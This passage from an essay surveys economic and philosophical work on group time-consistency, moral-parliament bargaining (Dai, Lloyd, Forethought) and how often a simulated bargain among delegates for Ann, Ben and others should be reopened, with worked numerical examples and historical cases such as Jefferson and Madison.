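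Jackson and Yariv's theorem applies to people who share a single stream of outcomes. Each person adds up yearly utilities, which rise smoothly with the amount and are discounted by a constant factor between 0 and 1. The group's own utility function must also be smooth and satisfy two conditions. The first is unanimity, which requires the group to prefer one stream to another if everyone in it does. The second, which they call time consistency, requires that the group's ranking of two streams stay the same if both are delayed by a year and the same outcome is added as the first year of each. The ranking also can't depend on what happens in years when the two streams are identical. Under these conditions, the group must use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, the group's ranking is that member's ranking.

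The proof begins with a 1960 theorem by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a group satisfying the second condition must discount every year by the same factor. Suppose no member discounts by that factor. If the group is more patient than every member, there is a delay that the group welcomes and every member rejects, which violates unanimity. If the group is less patient than every member, there is an early payment that the group welcomes and every member rejects, which also violates unanimity.

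The harder case is a discount factor between the members' own, such as 0.7 for Ann and Ben. Consider a change that adds 47 units of utility this year, removes 140 next year and adds 100 the year after. Ann values it at 47 − 70 + 25 = 2, and Ben at 47 − 126 + 81, which is also 2. At a discount factor of 0.7 it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2, so the group rejects a change that both its members want. Ann wants the change mainly for the early gain and Ben mainly for the late one, but at 0.7 the two gains together don't cover the loss in the middle. Jackson and Yariv show how to build such a case for any discount factor that no member has. A similar construction shows that the group's yearly utilities must also be those of the member whose discount factor it uses.

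The result holds only when people differ in patience and there are more than two periods. With only two periods, an average discount factor works. If everyone is equally patient, the system can add up their utilities without any reversal. Jackson and Yariv also apply the theorem to bargaining, provided the outcome can be described as maximizing some utility function for the group. They conclude that designers of a bargaining procedure may need commitment devices.

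Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, points out that a group can be "dictatorial", meaning that it follows one member's ranking, without always following the same person. For example, a rule that always follows the member with the median discount factor counts as dictatorial, even though that member can change when the others' patience does. According to Pakhnin, the median member's favourite plan also wins a majority vote against every other member's favourite. But if people can propose any plan, a majority made up of the most and least patient members can defeat it, and majority voting cycles between plans without settling on one.

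### People who plan for others

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, had 60 people act as social planners for groups of three. The experiment used coloured tokens in place of dates. A blue token was worth one cent to everyone. A red token was worth one cent times the receiver's assigned discount factor, and a grey token was worth one cent times the square of that factor. This let the experimenters set each person's patience exactly.

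In one choice, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. The planner could give them 105 blue tokens, worth 105 cents to each, or 160 red tokens, worth 32 and 144 cents respectively. The third member got 80 cents either way. Another choice delayed both options by one period, so that 105 red tokens were worth 21 and 95 cents, and 160 grey tokens were worth 6 and 130. More than a third of the planners chose the earlier option in the first choice and the later option in the second. Across all such choices, three-quarters of the planners showed present bias, and only one of the 60 was consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. About a third chose as if maximizing the total payoff, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

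Millner and Heal object that this experiment tested stationarity rather than dynamic consistency. Each planner made a series of single choices, no time passed between the dates, and nobody returned to a plan after its first step. To test dynamic consistency, an experimenter would have to let planners choose a stream of payments, give the group the first one, and then ask the planners to choose again among the rest. The results show that people who try to be fair to both the patient and the impatient usually give up stationarity, but not that they would later break their plans.

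An experiment in which time did pass had a very different result. For *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) recruited 60 people at the University of Rennes for three sessions, four weeks apart. In each session, participants said how much money sooner would be as good to them as a fixed sum later. They answered alone and in groups of five, which discussed the question and then voted. Individuals were impatient and tended to be inconsistent, while the groups made patient and highly consistent decisions.

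These were small groups choosing between single payments, which Jackson and Yariv consider easier than choosing between whole streams. Still, the experiment suggests that discussion can partly substitute for commitment. Delegates in a simulated bargain might get the same benefit if they keep a record of what they agreed and why, though nobody has tested this with differing discount factors.

### Keeping the original weights

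Millner and Heal also dispute the theorem's interpretation. In their view, Jackson and Yariv's second condition combines stationarity with time invariance, because it assumes that the group uses the same utility function at every date. A group that takes account of its members' differing patience can't be stationary, but it can still be consistent if it isn't time-invariant.

To stay consistent over time, the system keeps the weights from the original agreement and discounts them every year, on the same schedule that Pitis derived for AI agents. Millner and Heal prove that these are the only weights that keep a group consistent when it maximizes a weighted sum and at least two people with different discount factors always have nonzero weight.

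In year 5, Ann's weight is proportional to 0.5⁵, or 0.031, and Ben's to 0.9⁵, or 0.590. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. The smaller festival is then worth 10, and the larger one, a year away, is worth 14 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 12.3. The system waits, as it planned to in year 0. Keeping the agreement consistent in this way means that Ben now makes nearly all the decisions.

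Whether that is unfair to Ann depends on what she has already had. Millner and Heal imagine identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a cousin's fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends hers, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner looks at the twins afresh, sees that only their bank balances differ in any relevant way, and gives Ada some of Bertha's savings to make the balances equal again. A consistent planner would not move the money. Millner and Heal expect most people to think that Ada should live with her past choices.

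Millner and Heal support this with a second way of reading the shifting weights. A system that gives Ann 5 per cent of the weight in year 5 chooses exactly as it would if it kept the weights equal and counted each person's utility over the whole period since the agreement began. On that reading, Ann used most of her influence early, when she cared about it most, rather than losing it. But Ann's choices can't show whether this is the right way to measure how well her life is going in year 5, because the past is the same under every option still open to her. Millner and Heal therefore accept that the choice between consistency and time invariance is an ethical one.

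Some evidence suggests that households behave this way. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending in which Adams and colleagues firmly rejected the combination of consistency and time invariance but found considerable support for a model whose weights shift in this way. Adams and colleagues took this as a sign that households are inconsistent, but Millner and Heal think it shows that families keep track of what each member has already had.

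The defence works better for the twins than for the festival. Ada had her own money and spent it on herself, whereas Ann and Ben share everything the system does, so Ann got more in the early years only if the system favoured her wishes. If nothing worth disputing came up before year 5, she traded away her influence for very little.

The disadvantage also grows with time. Pakhnin reports that when people consume separately, every efficient plan eventually leaves everyone but the most patient with almost nothing, however small the difference in patience. If Ann's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, Ben's weight would still pass three times hers in year 99, which is enough in the earlier example to give him both domains. A family might never notice such a small difference, but an AI system's objective could last long enough for it to matter.

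Pakhnin's survey describes two ways to avoid this. A planner who expects to reverse her decisions can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Ben's delegate does this when it refuses the swap, and the result can be worse for both sides. The other way, from Feng and Ke, weakens the unanimity requirement. They treat the people alive at each date as a separate generation, and the planner has to follow a unanimous preference only if every generation shares it. Today, Ann and Ben both want the change that added 47, removed 140 and added 100. By next year the 47 will be in the past and only the loss and the later gain will remain, so both would then oppose it. A planner who counts next year's Ann and Ben may therefore refuse the change. In the simplest version, where people differ only in patience, the planner can use one constant discount factor for everyone, as long as it is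 higher than the least patient person's. This gives all three kinds of consistency, but it overrules something everyone alive now wants.

### When the values themselves have changed

In all of these results, Ann's and Ben's preferences stay the same and only the date changes. If Ben comes to care about something new, a new decision needn't violate dynamic consistency, which applies only when nothing unexpected has happened. Someone who still wants the original agreement to stand needs a further argument, and there are two main candidates.

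One argument for consistency is that an inconsistent system can be exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a "money pump" in which Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He pays a dollar each time he trades for a computer he prefers, and after three trades he has his original computer and three dollars less. Alex's preferences are circular at a single moment, but a system that reverses its preferences over time can also lose money. Suppose Ann and Ben's system holds the right to the year 5 festival. In year 0, a trader offers to exchange it for the year 6 festival for a fee of 0.1 from each of them, and the system accepts. In year 5, the trader offers the original festival back for the same fee. The system accepts again because it now prefers 9.9 for each immediately to waiting another year, so Ann and Ben end up with the festival they started with after paying the fee twice.

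The trader makes money here because the system doesn't predict its own reversal. If it did, it would refuse the first trade. If Ben's values change without warning, the trader can't plan on the change either, and the system loses at most the cost of one change of direction. People take the same kind of loss when they sell a piano they no longer play, and nobody calls them irrational. But a trader who could talk Ben into new values and back out of them could collect a fee each time. This risk is a good reason to investigate what caused a change before acting on it, but a weaker reason to ignore all changes.

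The argument from lost swaps is stronger. Suppose Ann has had year 1 and then sincerely comes to value year 2 at 3, as Ben does. In a fresh bargain they split year 2 equally, so Ben gets 1.5. He got the same when her values hadn't changed and she simply wanted more, so her sincerity makes no difference to his loss. If changed values always cancel old agreements, nobody can safely give something up now in return for something later. The same problem affects bargains made while neither party knew who would benefit.

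But a small risk of reopening needn't prevent the swap. If Ben thinks there is a probability *p* that Ann's values will change and the agreement will lapse, he expects 3 − 1.5*p* from the swap and 2 from bargaining each year, so he should accept as long as *p* is below two-thirds. A rule that lets Ann reopen whenever she likes, or whenever she says she has changed, would deter him. A rule that allows reopening only after rare and well-established changes preserves most of the gain.

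The opposing argument is that a group with new values is a different chooser, so it doesn't contradict itself by choosing differently. Millner and Heal come close to this argument in their second example. A nation finds an oil field large enough to last for generations. Some citizens want to use it up quickly and others want to save it for their descendants, and the people alive in each period decide how much to extract. Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible than consistency as a description of what will happen, because each generation weighs only its own members' opinions.

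They say that this is only a description and doesn't show that the living ought to decide afresh. It also concerns different people, so applying it to the same people with different values takes a further step. A defender of consistency can reply that Ann in year 2 remembers making the deal and still has whatever she gained from it. Ada's tastes at 70 may be nothing like her tastes at 60, but few people would give her Bertha's savings for that reason. Values also tend to change gradually, so there may be no date on which the old group ends and a new one begins.

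But Ann owes Ben year 2 because she took year 1, and she would owe it to him whether or not she had stayed consistent. No such debt exists if nobody has given anything up. If Ben had come to prefer the earlier festival by year 5, keeping the original plan would serve neither of them, and the only objection to changing it would be that it was the original plan. Cases in which only one person's preferences change are harder, and they depend partly on whether a person's earlier or later preferences have more authority. Still, an agreement can protect Ben's claim to year 2 without fixing every later choice, so a revision procedure doesn't seem to need dynamic consistency across all changes of value.

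## Deciding which earlier deals still bind

Ann and Ben each eventually get something when they swap years, but a trade across possible futures can leave one side with nothing, because only one of those futures happens. Wei Dai's 2014 post on the moral parliament described a puzzle about such trades.

### Wei Dai's puzzle

Dai begins with two people, Tom and Eve, who don't know how much computation the universe can support. They give even odds to a small universe, which allows about 10¹²⁰ operations, and a vastly larger one. Tom wants as much happiness as possible to exist, however far in the future, so nearly everything he cares about depends on the universe being large. Eve cares about her own life, mostly the next few years. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, and that if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom willingly risks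 ten times what he could receive because money could do much more for his aims in a large universe.

Suppose that one person has 80 per cent credence in Tom's view and 20 per cent in Eve's. In the person's moral parliament, Tom's delegates hold 80 votes and Eve's hold 20, whichever universe turns out to be real. Tom's delegates offer their 80 votes in the small universe for Eve's 20 votes in the large one. Eve's delegates care equally about both cases, so they gain by exchanging 20 votes for an even chance of 100 or none, which averages 50. Tom's delegates gain if a vote in the large universe matters more than four times as much to them as a vote in the small one. Both sides accept the deal. Physicists then find that the universe is small, so Eve's view controls all the person's decisions, even though the person thinks it is probably wrong.

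Dai thought something like this should already have happened to him. Physicists had once considered unlimited computation possible, but their best estimate of the computation available had since become finite. Delegates who cared about the very long term would have traded away their votes on what to do in the universe he actually lives in. Yet he still cared about the long term, and he asked whether he should act as if his delegates had made the deal and stop caring.

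Keeping the deal looks wrong because the person never made the trade herself, and the discovery, which was about physics, gave her no reason to think better of Eve's view. But dropping the deal looks wrong too, because both views favoured it in advance. Dai points out that a person who forbids such trades will sometimes choose an option that every view she takes seriously ranks below another available option. One reader suggested that the delegates should make their deals conditional on later discoveries, but this deal already is, which is how Tom's view lost its votes.

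### Contracts rewritten with today's evidence

The main proposed answer comes from Lloyd, in a forum reply to Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), an essay on bargaining among the moral theories in one person's mind. Lloyd accepts that on the most obvious version of a bargaining theory, the "dead hand" of past evidence governs the person. He proposes that she instead honour the contracts her delegates would have made earlier if they had had the evidence she has now. If Tom's delegates had known that the universe was small, votes in a large one would have been worthless to them, so they would have sold nothing. The person therefore keeps giving Tom's view 80 votes and Eve's 20.

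This gives a sensible result after the discovery, but it doesn't answer Dai's point about the time before it. A person who always follows Lloyd's rule gets the 80 to 20 division in both universes, even though the trade was better according to both views before the discovery.

Lloyd's property rights theory develops the rule in detail. Each moral theory has a delegate that owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in the theory, and delegates make contracts when both sides gain. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, one delegate wants to fund a fertility programme and another a contraception programme, and the two gifts would cancel out. Both delegates do better by contracting to buy malaria nets, which neither ranks first.

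Contracts can also cover risks. In one of Lloyd's cases, a person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and a 20 per cent chance of another 100 later. She can buy G or H now, and could buy I or J later. The theories value a unit of each as follows.

| | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 2 | 1 | 1 | −16 |
| Second theory | 1 | 2 | −6 | 1 |

If the second lot of money arrives, the second delegate will want to spend its half on J, which would be a disaster according to the first theory. The first delegate therefore makes a deal to insure against this. It spends its 50 units on H now instead of G, and in return the second delegate promises to spend 25.21 of its later 50 units on I instead of J. That figure is the midpoint between the least the first delegate would accept, 14.71 units, and the most the second would give, 35.71.

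Suppose the money does arrive. The person could honour the contract as signed, which Lloyd calls the "Obvious Response". Lloyd rejects this because the first theory would then benefit from the person's earlier ignorance. If both delegates had been certain that the money was coming, the second would have promised only 5.04 units for the same price, so Lloyd holds that the person should now move only 5.04 units from J to I.

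The cover shrinks to a fifth because the event had a one-in-five chance of happening, and a premium buys only a fifth as much cover against a certainty as against a one-in-five risk. Lloyd's rule would shrink ordinary insurance too. Someone who pays $100 to insure against a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10,000 in a fire would get about $100 after the fire, because an insurer who knew it was coming would have offered no more. The rule therefore does cancel honest insurance, or at least the part that makes it worth buying.

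Lloyd's own utilities show how much the insured side loses. The last row below gives each theory's expected utility at signing if the delegates make the contract and the person later applies Lloyd's rule.

| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 100 |
| Contract honoured as signed | 35.71 | 114.71 |
| Contract signed, then recalculated | −32.86 | 142.94 |

The first delegate would have done better with no contract. It signs because Lloyd's model stipulates that delegates believe contracts about later choices will be rigorously enforced. He sees no contradiction in this, because each new choice gets a new model that replaces the old one. That defence is reasonable when delegates are only a device for working out what one person ought to do, since a lapsed contract doesn't harm a moral theory. But a delegate for a real person would serve its principal badly if it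 made concessions for insurance that it falsely believed would be honoured, and a delegate that knew the truth would refuse the deal.

The difference matters once the bargaining is among people, as in Lloyd's *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining* (2024). In Dai's original scheme for a simulated bargain, the delegates compromise because none of them knows who will win the draw. Applying Lloyd's rule to the result of the draw would therefore cancel the founding agreement. A designer using the rule must at least exempt the risks that the agreement was meant to cover.

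The rule handles swaps across time much better. Lloyd describes a case much like Ann and Ben's two years, in which each theory's delegates give up the decision that matters less to their theory, and both theories go from 750 to 1,100. Nothing in that swap depends on ignorance, so delegates with today's evidence would make it again and it still binds. The rule would undo Ann and Ben's bet on the winter and return them to 3 each, since neither would have taken the bet knowing the weather. People who think such bets are unfair will count this in the rule's favour.

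### When the person's outlook changes

Lloyd treats a change of moral outlook like new evidence. Suppose one theory's delegate gives up resources today in return for resources next year, and the person then loses most of her confidence in that theory. Lloyd holds that the delegate's claim should shrink with her confidence. In his full procedure, she reconstructs the series of choices she has faced, giving each theory a share that matches her present credence and every delegate her present evidence. She should then do what the resulting contracts require of her now.

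This seems right for a theory that hardly anyone believes any more. The closest equivalent in a simulated bargain is to reduce a principal's weight and then reduce everything that principal had already gained by making concessions, which looks more like confiscation.

The procedure also ignores what the person actually did. If she should have followed the first theory in year 1 but didn't, she must still follow the second in year 2. Lloyd's reason is that the first theory did, in a sense, get its part of the deal, because it determined what she ought to have done in year 1. Ann would hardly accept this reasoning if the system had failed to give her year 1 and then required her to give up year 2.

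Ben has a similar complaint if Ann has year 1 and then comes to value the years as he does. If she had always valued them that way, the delegates would have had nothing to trade and might well have split both years equally. If the system now applies that split to year 2 alone, Ben gets 1.5, the same as in a fresh bargain. The system could instead count year 1 as part of Ann's share. Year 1 is worth 1 to her by her new values, so a third of year 2 would bring her total to 2. The remaining two-thirds would also give Ben 2, which is still less than the 3 she promised him.

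### The case for binding deals made early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some valuable deals are possible only while the outcome is unknown, just as an owner can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and the paper is about the run-up to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would drive extremely rapid progress. Its argument is a reason not to postpone all large and lasting commitments until society knows more, as many people recommend.

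In the paper's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead big enough to take nearly everything. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so the utility of an amount is its base-10 logarithm, which is 4 for 10,000 units and 0 for 1 unit. The gamble therefore has an expected utility of 2 for each side, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, with a utility of about 3.7. Since each would accept anything over 100 units, they have 9,800 units to negotiate over.

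This surplus shrinks as the odds move away from even. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it needs about 3,981 units to prefer a deal and the other side needs about 2.5, which leaves a surplus of 6,016. At 99 per cent, the surplus is only 879. An even split remains acceptable to both sides until one side's chance reaches about 92 per cent. Forethought also shows that waiting reduces the expected surplus whatever the starting odds, provided both sides learn from the same evidence. That evidence may move the odds closer to even or further away, but the possible losses in surplus outweigh the possible gains.

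The example depends heavily on the logarithm. To a government that valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an even split, so that government would have no reason to sign. The deal also requires someone to hold the winner to it. Forethought suggests AI systems that enforce the terms even against the party that built them, or a jointly built enforcement body, but is fairly unsure whether either would work. One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum summary of the paper, proposed that the two countries instead build a single AI with a shared objective, which would also handle enforcement. Another preferred that the countries first agree not to build such a system until people broadly agree on how to make it safe.

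Another of Forethought's examples is much like Tom and Eve's trade. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain moral view is correct, in which case her resources will do a hundred times as much good. Ben values his resources the same either way. Each holds 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the view proves correct, and Ava agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to 1,039.6, and Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4. Ava will most likely lose 6 units and get nothing in return, but nobody would think that a reason to let her keep them. The same trade seemed strange in Dai's case because a single person had to live with the result.

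None of these deals requires the parties to disagree about the odds, so Mongin's objection to agreement for opposite reasons has much less force against them than against the bet on the winter. But Lloyd's rule would cancel the deal between the two powers just when it was needed, because the United States would have had no reason to offer China half if both had known that the United States would win.

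### Deals made before people are wise enough

Forethought's main worry is that people would make enormous decisions before they are wise enough to make them. Children aren't allowed to marry or take on debt because they may not fully understand what they would be giving up. Adults could be in a similar position when deciding about a future they can barely imagine. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most had no experience of share markets and were struggling with very high inflation, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

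Forethought distinguishes this worry from ordinary regret. Every bet and insurance contract has a loser who later wishes they hadn't agreed to it, and both parties know this when they agree. The regret that matters is the kind a person would feel even without knowing the outcome, because they now see that they reasoned poorly.

One safeguard is to void a deal if a party seriously misjudged it, given what was knowable at the time. Courts already release people from some contracts because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but not because of poor judgement alone. Forethought would consider wider grounds and suggests the parties could name a future AI model to decide whether they had reasoned badly. Whoever controlled that model would control whether the deal still binds, so the parties would also need to agree on how to choose and test it.

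A cap limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge the reasoning. Forethought mentions 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim on future resources as a possible limit. Under the same cap in Dai's puzzle, Tom's delegates could sell at most 8 of their 80 votes in the small universe, which would leave them with 72 votes to Eve's 28. Without the cap, Eve would hold all 100. But a cap restricts good deals as much as bad ones. With a 10 per cent cap, the two powers could share only a small part of what they were competing for.

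Forethought also suggests admitting only people who can show that they understand the deal, but concedes that it would be hard to agree on how much understanding to require. In a simulated bargain, the delegates do the reasoning, so testing the principals would not show whether the deal was understood. Designers would have to check that each delegate describes the stakes as its principal would after a proper explanation. They could explain a sample of deals to real people and compare how those people and their delegates describe the stakes.

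### A test for release

A party that wants to be released may have had bad luck, may have reasoned badly when it signed, or may have changed its values since. Courts have to reconstruct a person's earlier state of mind from documents and testimony. The designers of a simulated bargain could store the delegates and their evidence on the day of signing, and later run the negotiation again with one thing changed at a time. Nobody has tried this, but the procedure would be simple to describe:

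1. Keep the original evidence and values, but correct any errors in how the delegate modelled its principal or reasoned about the deal. If the delegate now refuses, the deal rested on a mistake.
2. If it still accepts, add what people have learned since. If it now refuses, the party had bad luck.
3. If it accepts even then, replace the principal's old values with the new ones. If it refuses only at this step, the reason is a change of values.

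Suppose Tom's delegates sold their 80 votes, a deal they would accept only if his view valued votes in the large universe more than four times as much as votes in the small one. If someone had overestimated this ratio and it was really two, the delegates would refuse the deal in the first run, which would reveal the mistake. If the ratio really was a million, they would accept in the first run and refuse only in the second, once they knew that the universe was small.

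| Reason for wanting release | Contract kept as signed | Lloyd | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | No release | Release | No release |
| Mistake at the time | No release | Release, because the rebuilt contract corrects it | Release if the mistake was serious and avoidable |
| Later change of values | No release | Release in proportion to the loss of credence | No release for the change alone |

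The last entry under Forethought is partly interpretation. Forethought warns that people may sign deals because of moral mistakes they later recognise, and it would presumably treat these as errors of reasoning rather than changes of taste. For values that simply drift, it proposes limiting how long a deal lasts.

For a bargain among real people, Forethought's answers on bad luck and mistakes seem better than Lloyd's. If bad luck released people from a deal, no delegate would accept a risk on another's behalf. A mistake is a good reason to void a deal, but both sides should then return what they received, or Ann could enjoy year 1 and then claim that her delegate had misunderstood her. Losers will also tend to describe their bad luck as a mistake, so whoever judges the first run shouldn't know how things turned out, and should compare many runs if the delegates don't always give the same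 answer.

Neither view quite fits a change of values in a bargain among people, because Lloyd's rule lets the person who changed escape a debt, and an agreement that never allows release keeps serving wishes that nobody has any more. It seems fairer to ask whether the other party has already given something up, which is the test that protects Ben's claim to year 2. An insurer has given something up even in years without a fire, because it carried the risk. If neither side has given anything up yet, a party whose values have sincerely changed has a much stronger case for asking to renegotiate.

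## Deciding when to reopen the bargain

A principal with a good case for new terms also needs a chance to make it. The revision procedure can rule out further bargaining, schedule it at fixed intervals, trigger it when some measurement passes a threshold, or let any principal demand it.

| Schedule | What it protects | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Swaps across time and bets on the future | The terms fit people's wishes less and less | Someone breaks the agreement, or nobody can and complaints pile up |
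| At fixed intervals | Planning between known dates | A full round even if little has changed, and a long wait if much changes early | Principals manoeuvre as the date approaches |
| When a measured trigger is met | The agreement, against needless rounds | Constant measurement | Rounds follow errors or manipulation, or none follows a real change |
| On demand | People whose change nobody foresaw | Trust in promises about later years | Demands never stop, and delegates refuse to give up anything now for something later |

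The people who demand a new round may not be the ones whose values have changed, so reopening on demand can respond to the wrong people even though it looks like the most responsive option. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, studied treaties in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. They argue that states renegotiate after learning what their promises mean legally and politically, and they link this learning to arbitration cases. A state that has just had to defend itself against an investor may have made a mistake when it signed, or may have had bad luck. Either way, it may still want the same things as before.

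If the bargain is reopened at fixed intervals, whatever has happened, nobody has to judge the reasons for reopening it. The designer then has to choose the length of the interval.

### A model of the interval

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A round of bargaining costs *c*, and the rounds are *T* years apart. The yearly loss from outdated terms is zero just after a round and *k* × *t* after *t* years. Over the whole interval the loss adds up to *kT*²/2, which is *kT*/2 a year, and the round itself adds *c*/*T* a year. The average yearly cost is therefore

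*c*/*T* + *kT*/2.

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at

*T* = √(2*c*/*k*).

If *c* is 8 and *k* is 0.25, the best interval is 8 years and the average cost is 2 a year. If simulating the negotiation cuts *c* to 0.08, the best interval falls to 0.8 years and the average cost to 0.2 a year. The best interval is proportional to the square root of *c*, so making *c* a hundred times smaller makes the interval only ten times shorter.

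The loss would grow in this way if people's wishes wandered at random and the harm rose with the square of the distance between their wishes and the terms. If their wishes moved steadily in one direction, the harm would grow slowly at first and then faster, and the same saving would shorten the interval less than fivefold.

Economists have found the same trade-off with more careful models. In *On the Duration of Agreements*, Harris and Holmstrom (1987) asked why a borrower and a lender who could deal with each other forever would sign contracts that last several periods and then end. They explained this by the cost of acquiring information. According to Harstad's (2024) *On International Cooperation*, their result is that greater uncertainty shortens the best contract, while a higher cost of rewriting it or gathering information lengthens it.

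Before each round of a simulated bargain, somebody has to update the delegates' models of billions of people with new information, which may cost far more than the bargaining itself. A designer who counts only the cost of computing the bargain will set *c* too low and reopen the bargain too often.

### The cost of manoeuvring

Each round also gives the principals a reason to work on their bargaining positions beforehand. Suppose that before a round Ann can spend 1 unit to improve her position, for example by building up resources she could use without Ben, and that this wins her 1.5 units from him. Ben can do the same to her. Each gains 0.5 units by spending, whatever the other does. If both spend, their efforts cancel out and they lose 2 units in total.

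Using less computation doesn't remove the loss from manoeuvring before each round. If that loss is *m* per round, the best interval becomes √(2(*c* + *m*)/*k*). With *c* at 0.08, raising *m* from 0 to 2 lengthens the best interval from 0.8 years to about 4.1 and raises the average total loss from 0.2 a year to about 1.02.

If a designer overlooked the manoeuvring and reopened the bargain every 0.8 years, the average cost would be 2.7 a year. With the expensive human negotiations held every 8 years, the average would be only 2.25, even with the same manoeuvring. Cheaper rounds can therefore leave people worse off if the designer responds by holding too many.

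In Harstad's model of climate agreements, countries manoeuvre before a round of negotiations by investing less in renewable energy. They do so because a country that has already invested can cut its emissions cheaply, and so gets a smaller allowance in the next agreement. Agreements too short to allow for new investment can leave everyone worse off than having no agreement. Harstad concludes that the best term is longer when this problem is severe and shorter when the future is more uncertain. He has little to test the model on, since he counts only two global climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Kyoto's commitment periods lasted five and eight years, and countries update their Paris pledges every five years.

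In *Contracting on Time*, Guriev and Kvasov cite Paul Joskow's 1987 study of 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. Joskow argued that the length of a contract depended mainly on how closely the parties' investments were tied to that one relationship. A utility that builds its plant beside a single mine, for example, has a lot to lose in an early renegotiation.

Manoeuvring justifies longer intervals only if it wastes about as much before a short term as before a long one. If Ann and Ben's losses from it are proportional to the number of years they are competing for, the yearly loss is the same whatever the interval, and the best interval goes back to 0.8 years. Harstad's under-investment is mostly a fixed loss, because it occurs before a new round however long the old term was. Losses from haggling seem to depend more on what is at stake. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining,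 Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states bargain harder over a deal they expect to last, and delay it in the hope of better terms. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of international agreements and found that those with no end date had taken twice as long to negotiate as those with one.

### Learning, noise and triggers

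*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains until they have experience with it. They can sign one long agreement, or a short one followed by a renegotiation. Greater uncertainty about the division makes renegotiation more attractive. Noise (variation in outcomes that the agreement didn't cause) makes renegotiation less attractive because the states learn less from experience.

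Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Networked Nonproliferation* quotes the clause in which the parties agreed that after 25 years a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a further fixed period. By 1995, some early worries, such as the fear that the treaty would prevent European integration, had proved groundless. That year the parties extended it indefinitely.

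That sequence makes sense when the uncertainty is about how an agreement works, which experience can settle. However long a simulated bargain has been running, though, its designers can't conclude that people's values have stopped changing, so good performance over 25 years would be a weak reason to make it permanent.

Treaties in general fit Koremenos's account fairly well. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), she describes a random sample of 234 agreements, more than half of which had a limited term, and reports strong support for the hypothesis that uncertainty makes a limited term more likely. According to her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have a limited term. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing laws and institutions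 around a negotiation also strongly influence how long the agreement will run.

Noise is likely to be a practical problem for simulated bargaining. If two runs of the same bargain on the same day differ as much as two runs a year apart, renegotiating every year will mostly replace old terms with arbitrary new ones. Designers can measure the noise by repeating the bargain with nothing changed, which human negotiators cannot do.

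The same runs could also be used to trigger a renegotiation. For example, the delegates could hold a nonbinding trial bargain four times a year, and hold a binding round only if the result differed enough from the standing terms. At only 0.08 each, the trials would total 0.32 a year. If losses built up evenly, the trigger would save nothing, because a fixed date could reopen the bargain at the same moment. The trigger is more useful when preferences barely change for ten years and then shift sharply within a single year.

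False alarms would be common without a further check. If each trial has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, about a third of years will contain at least one. Requiring a second, independent run to confirm the result reduces that to about one year in 25.

Confirmation doesn't help against principals who misreport their wishes, since both runs would use the same distorted evidence. A trigger based on average satisfaction would probably also miss severe losses that fall on a few people. If one person in a hundred loses everything the agreement gave them and nobody else is affected, the average falls by only about 1 per cent. A fixed date for reopening the bargain, some years ahead, would at least ensure that such people were eventually heard.

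### Expiry dates and review dates

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation can bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that more than half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, so the majority that had passed a law would by then no longer exist. He concluded that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19. years" (as reproduced by Liberty Fund).

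Jefferson considered the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that a right of repeal is not as good as an expiry date, because an unwanted law can survive when representation is unequal and organised interests obstruct the majority.

Madison answered in February 1790. He thought that a government with an expiry date might lapse with nothing ready to replace it, and that frequent revision would create factions and weaken people's respect for old institutions. As the date approached, property would lose value, and those who wanted the old property laws renewed would fight violently with those who wanted new ones. He also pointed out that the living benefit from what the dead paid for, and can owe something in return. Ann still owes Ben the second year for roughly the same reason, because she has already enjoyed the first. Madison preferred to assume that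 people consent to a law unless they openly oppose it.

In terms of the model, Jefferson was concerned about the loss from outdated terms, and Madison about the burden of each round and the manoeuvring before it. Neither had much evidence of how large these problems were. Jefferson's figure also depends on eighteenth-century lifespans, and people can change their minds much faster than one generation replaces another.

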